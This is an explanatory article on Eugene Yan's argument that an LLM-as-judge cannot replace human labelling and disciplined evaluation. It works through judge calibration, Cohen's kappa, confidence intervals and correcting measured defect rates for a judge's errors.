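# Eugene Yan's argument that an LLM judge cannot replace a disciplined evaluation process

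## What did Eugene Yan argue, and what was he arguing against?

Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often have a second language model grade the first one's answers. In April 2025 the machine-learning engineer Eugene Yan argued, in *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, that this automatic grading cannot save a product whose makers don't study its outputs themselves. In his view, the grader extends the reading, labelling and experimenting that a team already does, so it can't help a team that does none of this work.

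Yan writes about product evals, which are repeatable tests of whether a particular AI product does what its users need. An eval for a shop's support bot might take two hundred real customer questions and check whether each reply states the refund rules correctly. A benchmark, by contrast, compares models in general on a fixed set of tasks, and its scores can be a poor guide to how well a particular product works. In their joint conference talk *What We Learned From A Year of Building With LLMs*, Yan, Husain and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model that scores 87 percent on a public test of writing database queries won't necessarily handle 87 percent of a company's data requests.

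Ordinary code can count the words in a model's reply or check its format, but it is very bad at deciding whether the reply is concise. People can decide that, but slowly. A judge (short for "LLM-as-judge") is a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs, for instance by deciding whether a reply agrees with the refund policy, pass or fail. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) attributes the spread of judges to these limits of code and people. The attraction is mostly speed. In his later guide, *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan says a good judge gets through hundreds of samples in minutes.

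But a judge is also a language model and has the same kinds of faults. Shankar and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a grading prompt can change the verdicts, and that a model choosing the best of several responses may favour one because of its place in the list. They also cite MIT researchers' claim that GPT-4 could ace the university's electrical engineering and computer science exam. Critics discredited the claim within hours, partly because GPT-4 had graded its own answers. These examples involve models from 2023 and early 2024, so Yan's case should not rest on them, but even a flawless judge would need someone to tell it what to look for.

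Yan writes as someone who builds these systems. According to AI Engineer's *Eugene Yan*, a conference profile, he ran machine learning at the online retailer Lazada and at a healthcare startup, then worked at Amazon on search, recommendations and LLM products for summarising, translating and answering questions. He was still there in December 2025, when he reported in *2025 Year in Review* (Yan, 2025) that he had been promoted to principal applied scientist. He joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2026, so he wrote the essay while at Amazon.

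### The belief and the case against it

Yan argues against the belief that one more tool, metric or judge will fix a struggling product. He names nobody who holds it, but he told his newsletter readers that he wrote the piece because he had seen many teams misunderstand evals. Other practitioners describe the same belief. O'Reilly's *Evals Are Not All You Need* complains that some people, perhaps most, take "evals" to mean a dashboard of AI judges that will magically solve their quality problems. In the 2024 talk, the consultant Jason Liu, who had worked with roughly twenty companies alongside his colleague Hamel Husain, mockingly advised businesses to keep buying shovels and trust the shovel to tell them where to dig. His software examples included a team that replaces its database when its document search disappoints, without finding out what went wrong. These accounts don't measure how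 common the belief is, but they suggest that some people do hold it.

Yan does not set out his case in numbered premises. It has three working parts, though, and they need different kinds of support.

One of Yan's arguments is that a judge needs labels. A label is a person's verdict on one output, usually pass or fail. If a judge passes 92 percent of a bot's replies, the replies could be good or the judge could be lenient. The only way to find out is to compare its verdicts with those of people who know what a good reply looks like. Yan calls this calibrating the judge, and it takes a decent number of careful labels. This part of the argument follows almost from logic alone.

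Another is that a team learns which failure modes matter by reading its data. A failure mode is a recurring, nameable way in which a product goes wrong, and every product has its own. A case that AI Engineer (2025) published from one of its conferences shows what can happen when a team doesn't learn them this way. The team had a judge scoring the relevance of its system's retrieved results and answers, and the scores in testing looked reassuring. After launch, users complained about problems the judge had missed, because it had given weight to matching keywords and too little to whether the product on offer met the user's request.

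Yan mostly implies the remaining part of his argument, which is that a team can't tell from a score why a failure happened or what to change. When he describes how to find causes, he tells the team to look at the retrieved documents, the reasoning traces and the faulty outputs. Many judges give reasons with their verdicts, but a reason such as "this reply contradicts the refund policy" only describes the reply. The team still has to find out whether the search step fetched the wrong page or the model ignored the right one, because those need different repairs.

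Yan concludes that judges "amplify" a team's existing annotation and feedback. More and better labels improve the judge, which lets the team monitor far more of its product's behaviour than it could by hand.

### Three practices

Yan mainly recommends that teams apply the scientific method as a repeating cycle. An invented example shows how this works.

An online shop has a support bot that answers questions from the shop's help pages. In the observing step, the team reads 100 conversations and finds 12 bad replies, most of which wrongly tell customers they can return sale items. For the labelling step, Yan recommends a set with about as many fails as passes, spread across the kinds of input the product gets, so the team searches its logs for more refund questions and labels replies until it has 40 passes and 40 fails. The balance matters because, on the original 100 conversations, a judge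 that passed everything would agree with the labellers 88 times while missing all 12 bad replies.

To form a hypothesis, the team reads the full record of each of the 40 failed conversations. In 30 of them, the search step never fetched the page on sale terms. In the other ten, the bot had the page but ignored it. Poor search looks like the bigger cause, so the team changes the search to take account of whether the customer's order was on sale. It also writes down beforehand that if the search now fetches the right page and the replies are still wrong, search was not the problem.

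Then the team runs the old and new versions on the same 80 questions. The old version, the baseline, fails 40 again. The new version still fails 11 of those and also fails two that the old version answered well, for a total of 13. That is a clear gain on a set the team deliberately loaded with failures, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers get a wrong answer. The team ships the change and starts on the remaining failures, mostly the ten cases where the bot had the right page and ignored it. Perhaps the prompt's demand for short, friendly replies makes the bot leave out the exception for sale items, which the team would test next.

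A judge becomes useful partway through this process. With 80 labels to check it against, the team can build one that tests refund replies for this specific fault and run it over thousands of conversations nobody has time to read. If the team had started by buying a judge for "helpfulness", it might have seen high scores throughout, because a wrong answer about refunds can still be polite and complete.

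The next practice is eval-driven development, which means defining success criteria as evals before building a feature, then running them after every change. Yan takes the idea from test-driven development, in which programmers write a test first and then the code that passes it. If the shop wanted its bot to cancel orders, the team would first write down what a correct cancellation involves. It would then score the simplest prompt that attempts a cancellation, and compare every later change to the prompt, search or model with that baseline. Yan says machine-learning teams have worked this way for decades, with validation and test sets in place of evals.

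The analogy is a bit loose, because a programmer normally expects code to pass every test every time. A language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so an eval yields a pass rate, and somebody has to decide what rate is good enough. Some practitioners also object to writing evals before anyone has seen the feature fail.

Yan's last practice is for people to keep sampling and labelling outputs after launch, even with a judge running. He also asks teams to study user feedback, including implicit feedback, which for the shop might be a customer who gives up on the bot and asks for a human. Explicit ratings help, but they are rarer and sometimes biased. New faults turn up after launch, which is one reason to keep looking. O'Reilly's *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part II)*, which Yan co-wrote, recommends reading samples every day because LLMs can fail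 so unpredictably. Yan and colleagues describe a startup that streams each new agent's outputs into its own chat channel for a couple of weeks, then moves to a daily batch. The judge can also change. In the case from AI Engineer, the team had not locked the version of the model behind its judge, and when that model changed, the same test case could get inconsistent verdicts.

The essay is more moderate than its title. Yan recommends LLM judges for monitoring at scale and grants that human annotators make mistakes too. In the later guide, he says tired annotators can miss as many as half of all defects. His complaint is that teams neglect the evaluation process. He reports no experiment, such as a comparison of teams that have only a judge with teams that have only a process, so the essay's support is his experience and the reasoning above.

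### Where the idea came from

Yan had already said much of this in 2024. In their joint talk, which grew out of an article they wrote together, he and his five co-authors described evals as part of a loop of collecting data, experimenting, deploying and monitoring. They traced that loop back to Toyota's practice of sending executives to the factory floor to look for themselves.

In October 2024 Yan built the idea into an app, which he describes in *AlignEval*. The app shows users inputs and outputs to mark as pass or fail, and keeps the screen for writing a judge's criteria locked until they have labelled 20 of them. (He thinks 20 is too few and suggests 50 to 100.) He put labelling first because teams that start with criteria, he says, tend to write some that are irrelevant, such as generic "helpfulness" or spelling errors that hardly ever occur, and others that no current model could meet.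 He blames ready-made evaluation products for encouraging the generic criteria. He says aligning the AI to human preferences is half the job, and the other half is to "calibrate human criteria to AI output".

Yan built this tool despite his own warning about tools, but it won't run until the user has done some of the reading. After 50 labels, it will try to improve the judge's prompt automatically. In the run Yan shows, a combined score for catching failures and avoiding false alarms rose from 0.571 to 0.722 on the examples used for tuning, and was 0.727 on the held-out examples. Each half had only about 25 examples, so these scores could easily change with a different sample.

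Yan quotes *Who Validates the Validators?* to support his claim that criteria come from reading outputs, and that paper has the best evidence for his position. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 proposes criteria and writes candidate checks while the user grades outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen then keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. Nine practitioners tried it for up to 40 minutes each, mostly on the task of extracting up to three well-known names from a tweet and describing them.

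The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change in criteria "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they accepted outputs that were mostly proper nouns.

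A more capable model would not obviously have helped. The participants all wanted a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the tool should ignore a name like Nike if it appeared only as "#Nike", while another wanted to keep the name and remove the symbol. Both got the same check for the symbol, which suited only one of them. A judge with ready-made criteria has this problem from the start, because somebody wrote those criteria before seeing the product's outputs.

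The paper also includes a small test that is closer to an experiment on Yan's claim. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, using criteria that people had chosen, with SPADE, an earlier system that generates its criteria automatically. On 100 product descriptions, SPADE's nine checks caught 49 percent of the bad outputs and EvalGen's four caught 73 percent. Both wrongly failed 39 percent of the good ones. On 84 medical transcripts, both systems caught 33 percent of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed fewer checks. These results modestly support human involvement, but they come from two datasets for which the researchers supplied both the criteria and the correct answers.

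Short sessions with nine people also can't show whether drift eventually stops. Shankar and colleagues suspect it doesn't, because the participants were fitting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new prompt or model will produce different ones. If they are right, a team may have to re-grade outputs and rethink its criteria whenever it changes either one.

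## How does his procedure turn labelled samples into a usable judge?

Yan's guide of November 2025 has three steps: label some outputs, align a judge with the labels, and run the judge after every change to the product. The first two steps produce the judge. To align it, in Yan's sense, a team revises the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the human labels. (AI safety researchers use "alignment" for a different problem, that of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.)

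### Labelling the outputs

A spreadsheet is enough to begin with. It has columns for the input, the output, any context needed to assess the output, and the label. For the shop's support bot, a row would hold a customer's question, the bot's reply, the help page on returns, and a label for whether the reply gets the return rules right.

Yan uses pass/fail labels for objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. For subjective ones, such as conciseness, he has people compare two outputs and record a win, a loss or a tie. People can fairly easily say which of two replies is more concise, even if they would struggle to say how short a concise reply must be. They need the tie option because the two outputs may be nearly identical. If labellers have to pick a winner, their choices add noise, and the team never learns that the difference was negligible.

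Yan advises against 1-to-5 scales. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is often subtle, and in his experience labellers give different scores even with a detailed rubric, so he expects a judge to struggle too. Managers sometimes ask for scores so they can move the passing threshold later. Yan says "exactly zero" of them have done so, and that they end up asking him for a threshold and reporting a pass rate. Husain and Shreya Shankar, the lead author of the EvalGen study, add in their guide *AI Evals* that labellers often choose the middle of a scale to avoid a hard decision. To track gradual progress, Husain and Shankar would use several pass/fail checks, for instance by counting how many of five expected facts a reply contains.

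Recent experiments offer more support for scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. The models' ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale when they used fine scales, such as 0 to 100, and by 0.55 when they used coarser ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six models with twelve people on 150 items and found the closest agreement on a scale of 0 to 5 and the weakest on 0 to 10. Neither study tests Yan's rule directly, because neither included a pass/fail version of the same items. Both also compared the models with averages over ten or more people, which few product teams can collect. So a model may well be able to use a scale, but Yan's objection is mostly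 about the people who have to label with it and act on the results.

Yan wants at least 50 to 100 fails among 200 or more labels. With hundreds of labels but only five fails, a team can barely tell whether its judge catches failures. Most products fail too rarely to supply enough examples, so the team has to look for bad outputs. Yan prefers to get them from a smaller, less capable model. It is asked for good answers and still makes mistakes, perhaps because it loses track of a long document, and he considers these mistakes close to the ones users will meet. He distrusts the popular alternative of asking a strong model to write faulty outputs on purpose. Invented faults tend to be too blatant or too subtle, and a judge tuned on them may miss the messier real ones.

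His own method has a weakness too. A small model's mistakes may be easier to spot than those of the model in the product, which would make the judge look better on the labelled set than it is. It seems safest to keep as many of the product's own failures as possible for the final test.

Once the judge is reasonably precise, it can help find more failures. The team runs it over unlabelled outputs and has people review those it flags, a technique called active learning. This saves a lot of reading, but Husain and Shankar warn that it favours the kinds of failure the judge can already detect, so they keep some randomly chosen outputs in every batch.

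### Aligning the judge with the labels

The judge starts as a prompt template that takes the input, the output and any supporting information and returns a label. The team runs it over labelled samples, reads the cases where the judge's label differs from the existing one, and revises the prompt. After many revisions, a prompt can fit the quirks of those samples, so Yan tunes it on 75 percent of them and holds back the other 25 percent to test the judge on outputs that weren't used in the tuning.

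He also builds one judge per criterion. He calls a single prompt that assesses five or ten qualities, such as faithfulness, relevance and tone, a "God Evaluator", and he has never seen one work well. A prompt with one criterion is easier to align, and when something goes wrong, the team knows which criterion to work on. The team can combine the verdicts with a simple rule, such as passing an output only if every judge passes it. It can also let some criteria block a release and work on improving others over time.

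The evidence that separate judges are more accurate is weaker than Yan's confidence suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three low-cost models over about 5,000 human-graded items from nine datasets. Each model judged each item twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in one request. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 were equal to within five percentage points, seven were inconclusive, two clearly favoured separate requests and two clearly favoured the single request. The separate requests cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much.

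But Rao and Callison-Burch used the same untuned criterion texts throughout, and their whole-rubric judges still returned a verdict for each criterion, unlike the catch-all judge Yan criticizes. Their result suggests that putting each criterion in a separate request doesn't improve accuracy by itself. Yan's better reason for separate judges is that they are easier to maintain, because a team can rewrite the prompt for one criterion without affecting the judges for the others.

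A judge comparing two outputs may favour one because of its position in the prompt, so Yan also runs every comparison twice. He puts the outputs between tags named "control" and "treatment" and swaps them for the second run, so that neither output gains an advantage from its position or tag name. If the judge prefers a different output the second time, he counts the pair as a tie.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) supports this rule. Across four judges, verdicts that stayed the same after a swap matched the reference answer 60 to 69 percent of the time, while verdicts that flipped matched it 47 to 51 percent of the time, about the rate of a coin toss. The team should still count its flips, because some judges produce far more than others. On the same collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 142 order-dependent verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 from Claude Haiku 4.5, which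 nearly always chose whichever summary came second. A judge like that would turn a large share of real differences into ties.

### Checking the judge

Yan measures a judge by recall, precision and Cohen's kappa. Suppose the shop's team has labelled 200 replies, 60 of them as fails. Its judge flags 48 of the 60 fails and 12 of the 140 passes.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
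| Labelled fail | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Labelled pass | 12 | 128 | 140 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Recall is the share of true failures that the judge flags: 48 / 60 = 80 percent. Precision is the share of its flags that are true failures. That is also 48 / 60 = 80 percent here, because the judge happened to flag 60 replies in all. The false alarm rate is the share of good replies that it wrongly flags: 12 / 140 = 8.6 percent. Yan puts recall first, since missed defects are what cost a product its users' trust, but he wants decent precision as well. (Precision will be lower on ordinary traffic, where failures are rarer than in this set.)

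The judge and the labels agree on 48 + 128 = 176 replies, or 88 percent, but a judge that passed everything would already reach 70 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement to expect by chance. The labellers fail 30 percent of the replies and so does the judge, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail a reply 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time and both would pass it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 58 percent. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

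kappa = (0.88 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.30 / 0.42 = 0.71

The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of exactly zero.

Yan calls a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 "substantial" and anything above 0.7 excellent. These labels are more generous than those on the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which researchers still commonly use. On that scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and "substantial" begins at 0.61. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), for example, reports 86.7 percent agreement between a judge and six human labellers, with a kappa of 0.71, and calls this substantial.

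The names are conventions, but they can mislead a team about how good its judge is. If the shop's judge caught only 39 of the 60 fails and wrongly flagged 21 good replies, its kappa would be 0.50, in the middle of Yan's "substantial" band, even though it missed more than a third of the failures. Recall and the false alarm rate are better guides to whether a judge is good enough, because a team can consider how much harm each kind of mistake does.

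They also show differences that accuracy does not. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models mark answers to 600 hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5 percent, though this figure is probably too high, since most of the "true" labels came from a near-unanimous vote of the judges themselves. The judges differed much more in the kind of errors they made. The share of errors that were wrong answers marked correct changed by as much as 56 percentage points when the model was switched, and fell by 29 with a more detailed prompt. A team that changes the model behind its judge should therefore check the judge against the labels again, even if the new model is just as accurate.

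An overall kappa can also hide a weak criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, a 2026 study, describes judges that rated chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three models reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but the kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. This is a good reason to score each criterion separately, even if one prompt covers them all.

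The table above is also flawed because it includes the 150 replies the team used to tune its prompt. A fairer test uses only the 50 replies the team held back, of which only about 15 are fails. If the judge catches 12 of the 15, its recall is again 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 55 to 93 percent. The judge might miss nearly half of all failures or hardly any. Even 100 labelled fails, the top of Yan's range, would leave only 25 for the test, and catching 20 of them would give an interval of 61 to 91 percent.

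Husain and Shankar divide the labels differently. They set aside 10 to 20 percent as examples that may go into the judge's prompt, 40 to 45 percent for revising it, and the other 40 to 45 percent for one final test. Where possible, they want 30 to 50 fails in that test. If the judge catches 40 of 50, the interval narrows to between 67 and 89 percent. Their split suits this kind of judge better because rewording a prompt takes fewer tuning examples than training a model from scratch. If the final test goes badly and the team revises the prompt again, it needs new test labels, because the old ones have influenced its decisions.

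### How good are the labels?

People sometimes ask Yan for judges with at least 90 percent accuracy. He replies that human labellers rarely reach that. He often sees a kappa as low as 0.2 to 0.3 between two people. He would call a judge a success if it had higher recall and consistency than human labellers.

These figures come from Yan's experience, and published ones vary widely. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 simulated mediations for how satisfied the parties would be, and their agreement was only 0.344. The judge's kappa with their majority verdict was about the same, at 0.358. On litigation risk, a less subjective question, the judge reached 0.672. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.80 between people over 1,994 items. A team can't tell from these figures how reliable its own labellers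 are, so it should have two people label some of the same outputs and measure their agreement.

Yan says tired people can miss half the defects, and a judge that matches their labels will miss them too. Suppose 60 of the shop's 200 replies are truly bad, but a tired labeller marks only 30 of them as fails. A perfect judge would flag all 60, but against these labels it would appear to raise 30 false alarms, giving it a precision of 50 percent and a kappa of 0.58. A judge that missed the same 30 replies as the labeller would get a perfect kappa of 1, and every revision of the prompt would push the judge towards repeating the labeller's mistakes. To find out whether a judge beats ordinary labellers, a team therefore needs better labels than ordinary labelling produces, at least for the test set. It can get them with shorter sessions, two independent readers and a careful second look at disagreements.

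In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain tells teams to rely on one person, their "principal domain expert", such as a lawyer for a legal product or the head of customer service for a support bot. The expert marks each output pass or fail and writes a critique explaining why, in enough detail for a new employee to understand. The critiques then go into the judge's prompt as worked examples. For the shop, a critique might read: "The reply is polite and cites the 30-day window, but the customer bought the coat on sale, so it promises a refund she can't have."

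Husain used this method at Honeycomb, a software company whose product turns plain-English questions into database queries. Phillip Carter, the company's expert, assessed the queries, and Husain revised the judge's prompt. After three rounds, the judge's verdicts matched Carter's more than 90 percent of the time. About half the queries were bad, so about 50 percent of the verdicts would have matched by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.8.

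A single expert gives the team a consistent standard, but it may be the wrong one, because experts in the same field can disagree a great deal. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that judges agreed with experts between 66 and 96 percent of the time across 13 studies. In one case, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of outputs but with the majority of experts on only 51 percent. A team could therefore align its judge very well with one expert and still ship replies that most specialists would reject. Husain does say that a team relying on its leaders for this role should regularly check the leaders' assumptions against user feedback.

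Laura Dietz's group at the University of New Hampshire also warns, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, that people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own tend to anchor on it. The group cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If a team feeds the resulting "corrections" back into the judge, it trains the judge on the judge's own verdicts. Dietz's group calls this the rubber-stamp effect.

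Yan's procedure mostly avoids this risk, because people label before a judge exists. The risk returns with active learning, where labellers may know that the judge has already flagged every sample they see. It is larger in Husain's method, because the spreadsheet he sent Carter included the model's critique and verdict beside each query. Carter said that reading the critiques made him realise he "wasn't being consistent" about some edge cases. The critiques may have sharpened his standards, but rising agreement doesn't separate changes in the judge from changes in Carter's own verdicts. A team can easily avoid this doubt by hiding the judge's verdict until the expert has recorded one.

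Dietz's group doesn't think independent labels are enough either, because people find it hard to grade a long answer against a complex rubric without help, and they interpret the rubric differently. This objection applies less to Yan's labels, since each one covers a single criterion. The group prefers to have experts list the information that a good answer to each request must contain, and have the model check for it. This approach would still suit the shop well, where the expert could list "sale items are final" as a required fact for some questions.

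Some outputs have no single right label. A reply might state the rule on sale items correctly but bury it in the last line, and a sensible expert could pass it or fail it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied the effect of making raters choose one verdict in such cases. People and models resolve the ambiguity differently, which distorts the measured agreement between them. The usual method is to choose a judge by its agreement with these forced choices. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, this led to judges that performed up to 31 percent worse than those the researchers chose by letting raters mark every verdict they found reasonable.

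This is a problem for strict pass/fail labels, but a small change would address it. Yan already allows ties when people compare two outputs, and a team could add a similar "could go either way" label to its pass/fail column. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, judges chosen with one rating per item and such an option were as good as those chosen with three forced ratings per item.

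## How does a team know that a change made the product better?

Yan's third step is to run the judges after every change to the product. He does this with an eval harness, which is code that runs all the judges over a dataset and reports the totals. Yan likes the results in a single row, so he can paste them into the spreadsheet where product managers track progress.

The harness saves the most time when the team connects it to the experiment pipeline, the code that generates outputs from a given version of the product. The team changes a setting, such as the prompt, the search or the model, and the pipeline regenerates all the outputs and passes them to the judges. To move from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's smaller models, Yan changes one line, starts the pipeline, gets lunch and checks the results. The team reruns everything because a change that fixes the shop's refund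 replies may spoil its delivery replies.

Yan describes a team that spent about four weeks on its harness, including defining criteria, collecting labels and aligning the judges. Stakeholders worried that this distracted from building the product. Over the next two weeks, the team ran dozens of experiments and arrived at a working product, and it ran a few hundred more experiments in the following months. Yan says this would have been impossible if people had needed to label outputs after each change. This is plausible, since labeling 200 outputs for each of 300 experiments would mean 60,000 labels.

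The story suggests that a harness lets a team try many more things. It can't show that the product ended up better than it would have without one, because there was no comparison team and Yan gives no defect rates. A team that can get four weeks for evaluation may also be better run than most. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar claim, also based on experience, that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days while others face weeks of testing.

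A team that runs hundreds of experiments can mistake chance differences for improvements. If it tests 100 changes that do nothing, about five will look like real differences at the usual 95 percent standard, and about half of those will look like improvements. It seems wise to keep a separate set of inputs for release decisions, so that the team doesn't judge the final version on the examples it used to choose that version.

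A harness also detects only the faults that its dataset and judges cover. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the instructions for Claude Code, its programming agent, to limit the length of the model's replies. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating users' complaints about quality, the company ran a broader set of evals, and one showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it.

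Even good scores on the right criteria don't prove that users are better off. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges at Netflix that check short explanations of why the service recommends a title. To find out whether the explanations were useful, Netflix showed them to only some members in a five-week test covering tens of millions of people. Sessions in which a member found something to play rose by 0.3 percent, an effect no judge could have measured.

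### How many outputs are enough?

Suppose the shop will release a new version of its bot only if fewer than 5 percent of replies are defective, which is the requirement in Yan's example. The team tests 200 replies and finds six defects, or 3 percent. Another 200 replies might have contained three defects or ten, so the team needs a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 percent of repeated samples. Yan's figures match the textbook formula, where p is the observed rate and n the number of replies:

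margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 200 replies, this gives 3 percent ± 2.4. The upper end is above 5 percent, so Yan would not count the requirement as met. With 12 defects in 400 replies, the margin shrinks to 1.7 and he would. (Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.) Wilson's method gives a different answer:

| Defects found | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
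| 6 of 200 | 0.6 to 5.4 percent | 1.4 to 6.4 percent |
| 12 of 400 | 1.3 to 4.7 percent | 1.7 to 5.2 percent |

By Wilson's interval, the second result doesn't meet the requirement either.

The textbook formula misleads here because it estimates the spread of possible results from the observed rate, which is very uncertain when there are few defects. If the true rate were 5 percent, 400 replies would contain 20 defects on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The observed 12 is 1.8 standard deviations below that average, within the usual cutoff of 1.96, so a true rate of 5 percent is still plausible. The textbook formula rules out 5 percent because it uses the standard deviation for a 3 percent rate, which is only 3.4. If a team found no defects in 50 replies, the textbook formula would give an interval of 0 ± 0, wrongly ruling out any rate above zero, while Wilson's interval would run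 from 0 to 7.1 percent.

Yan links to Anthropic's statistical guide, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends the textbook formula for confidence intervals on evals with many questions. The formula depends on the central limit theorem (CLT), and in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using it on small evals. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one instead.

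Yan's verdict on the 400 replies is still defensible. The team only needs to know whether the defect rate is too high, so it could use a one-sided 95 percent upper limit, which is 4.7 percent by Wilson's method. If it prefers the two-sided interval, it needs about 460 replies at the same 3 percent rate. It should choose between the two before it sees the results.

Both methods also assume that the replies are independent. Miller gives the example of a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the margin of error. The shop could have the same problem if its 400 replies came from 80 long conversations.

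To compare two versions, Miller recommends running them on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Suppose the old bot fails 20 of 400 questions and the new one fails 12. If the team treats these as separate samples, the improvement is 2 percentage points ± 2.7, which could be due to chance. But if comparing each question shows that the new bot fixed nine replies and broke one, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time. If it fixed 14 and broke six, the totals would be the same, but that probability would be about 12 percent. The team can also read the replies that got worse.

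### The judge's own mistakes

These intervals are calculated as if every counted defect were real. If an LLM judge counts the defects, its mistakes add error that Yan's interval does not include.

When checked against the labels, the shop's judge caught 80 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 8.6 percent of good replies. Suppose it grades 1,000 ordinary replies, of which 30 are bad. It flags 24 of the bad replies and 83 of the 970 good ones. The measured defect rate is then 10.7 percent, although the true rate is 3 percent, and only 24 of the 107 flags, or 22 percent, are correct. Even if the bot were perfect, the judge would flag 8.6 percent of its replies, so no version would pass if the team compared the raw rate with its 5 percent limit.

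This problem doesn't show up in the labelled set because 60 of its 200 replies were bad, a high enough share that 80 percent of the judge's flags were right. Precision and kappa depend on the mix of good and bad replies, unlike recall, which is calculated only from the bad ones, and the false alarm rate, which is calculated only from the good ones. On the ordinary replies, the same judge's kappa would be 0.32 instead of 0.71. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from Meta. On a set where 8.3 percent of responses broke the rules, a judge with 76 percent recall and a 15 percent false alarm rate had a precision of only 32 percent.

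A team can correct for these mistakes. The flagged rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

For the shop, that is (10.7 − 8.6) / (80 − 8.6), or 3 percent. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and tests it on votes in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. The judge's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models, and the correction brought the bias close to zero.

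But the accuracy of this result depends on the estimates of recall and the false alarm rate. If the shop's true false alarm rate were 7 percent instead of 8.6, the same 10.7 percent of replies flagged would mean a defect rate of 5.1 percent, and the bot would fail. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. With all 200 labels, it runs from zero to about 8.5 percent, however many replies the judge grades. With only the 50 labels the team held back from tuning, the upper end is about 13 percent.

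In this case the team would do better to measure the defect rate without the judge. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, when 3 percent of replies are bad, the corrected estimate needs about five times as many human labels as having people read a simple random sample. With recall still at 80 percent, the judge's false alarm rate would have to be about 1.4 percent for both methods to need the same number of labels. Better judges or easier tasks can change this. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on the chatbot votes beat direct human labelling, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

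Other corrections start from the defect rate in a human-labelled sample and adjust it using the judge's verdicts on a much larger one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a 2026 paper, finds that these corrections give tighter intervals than the simple formula. But Lee and colleagues show that they become biased when the labelled sample doesn't resemble ordinary traffic. A team with Yan's balanced set should therefore use the simple formula or label a new random sample of ordinary traffic.

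A judge is more useful for comparing two versions, because false alarms inflate both counts. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's recall and its false alarm rate, which is 0.71 for the shop. If defects fell from 5 percent to 3 percent, the measured drop would be 1.4 points instead of 2. The team can make up for this by grading more outputs, which costs little.

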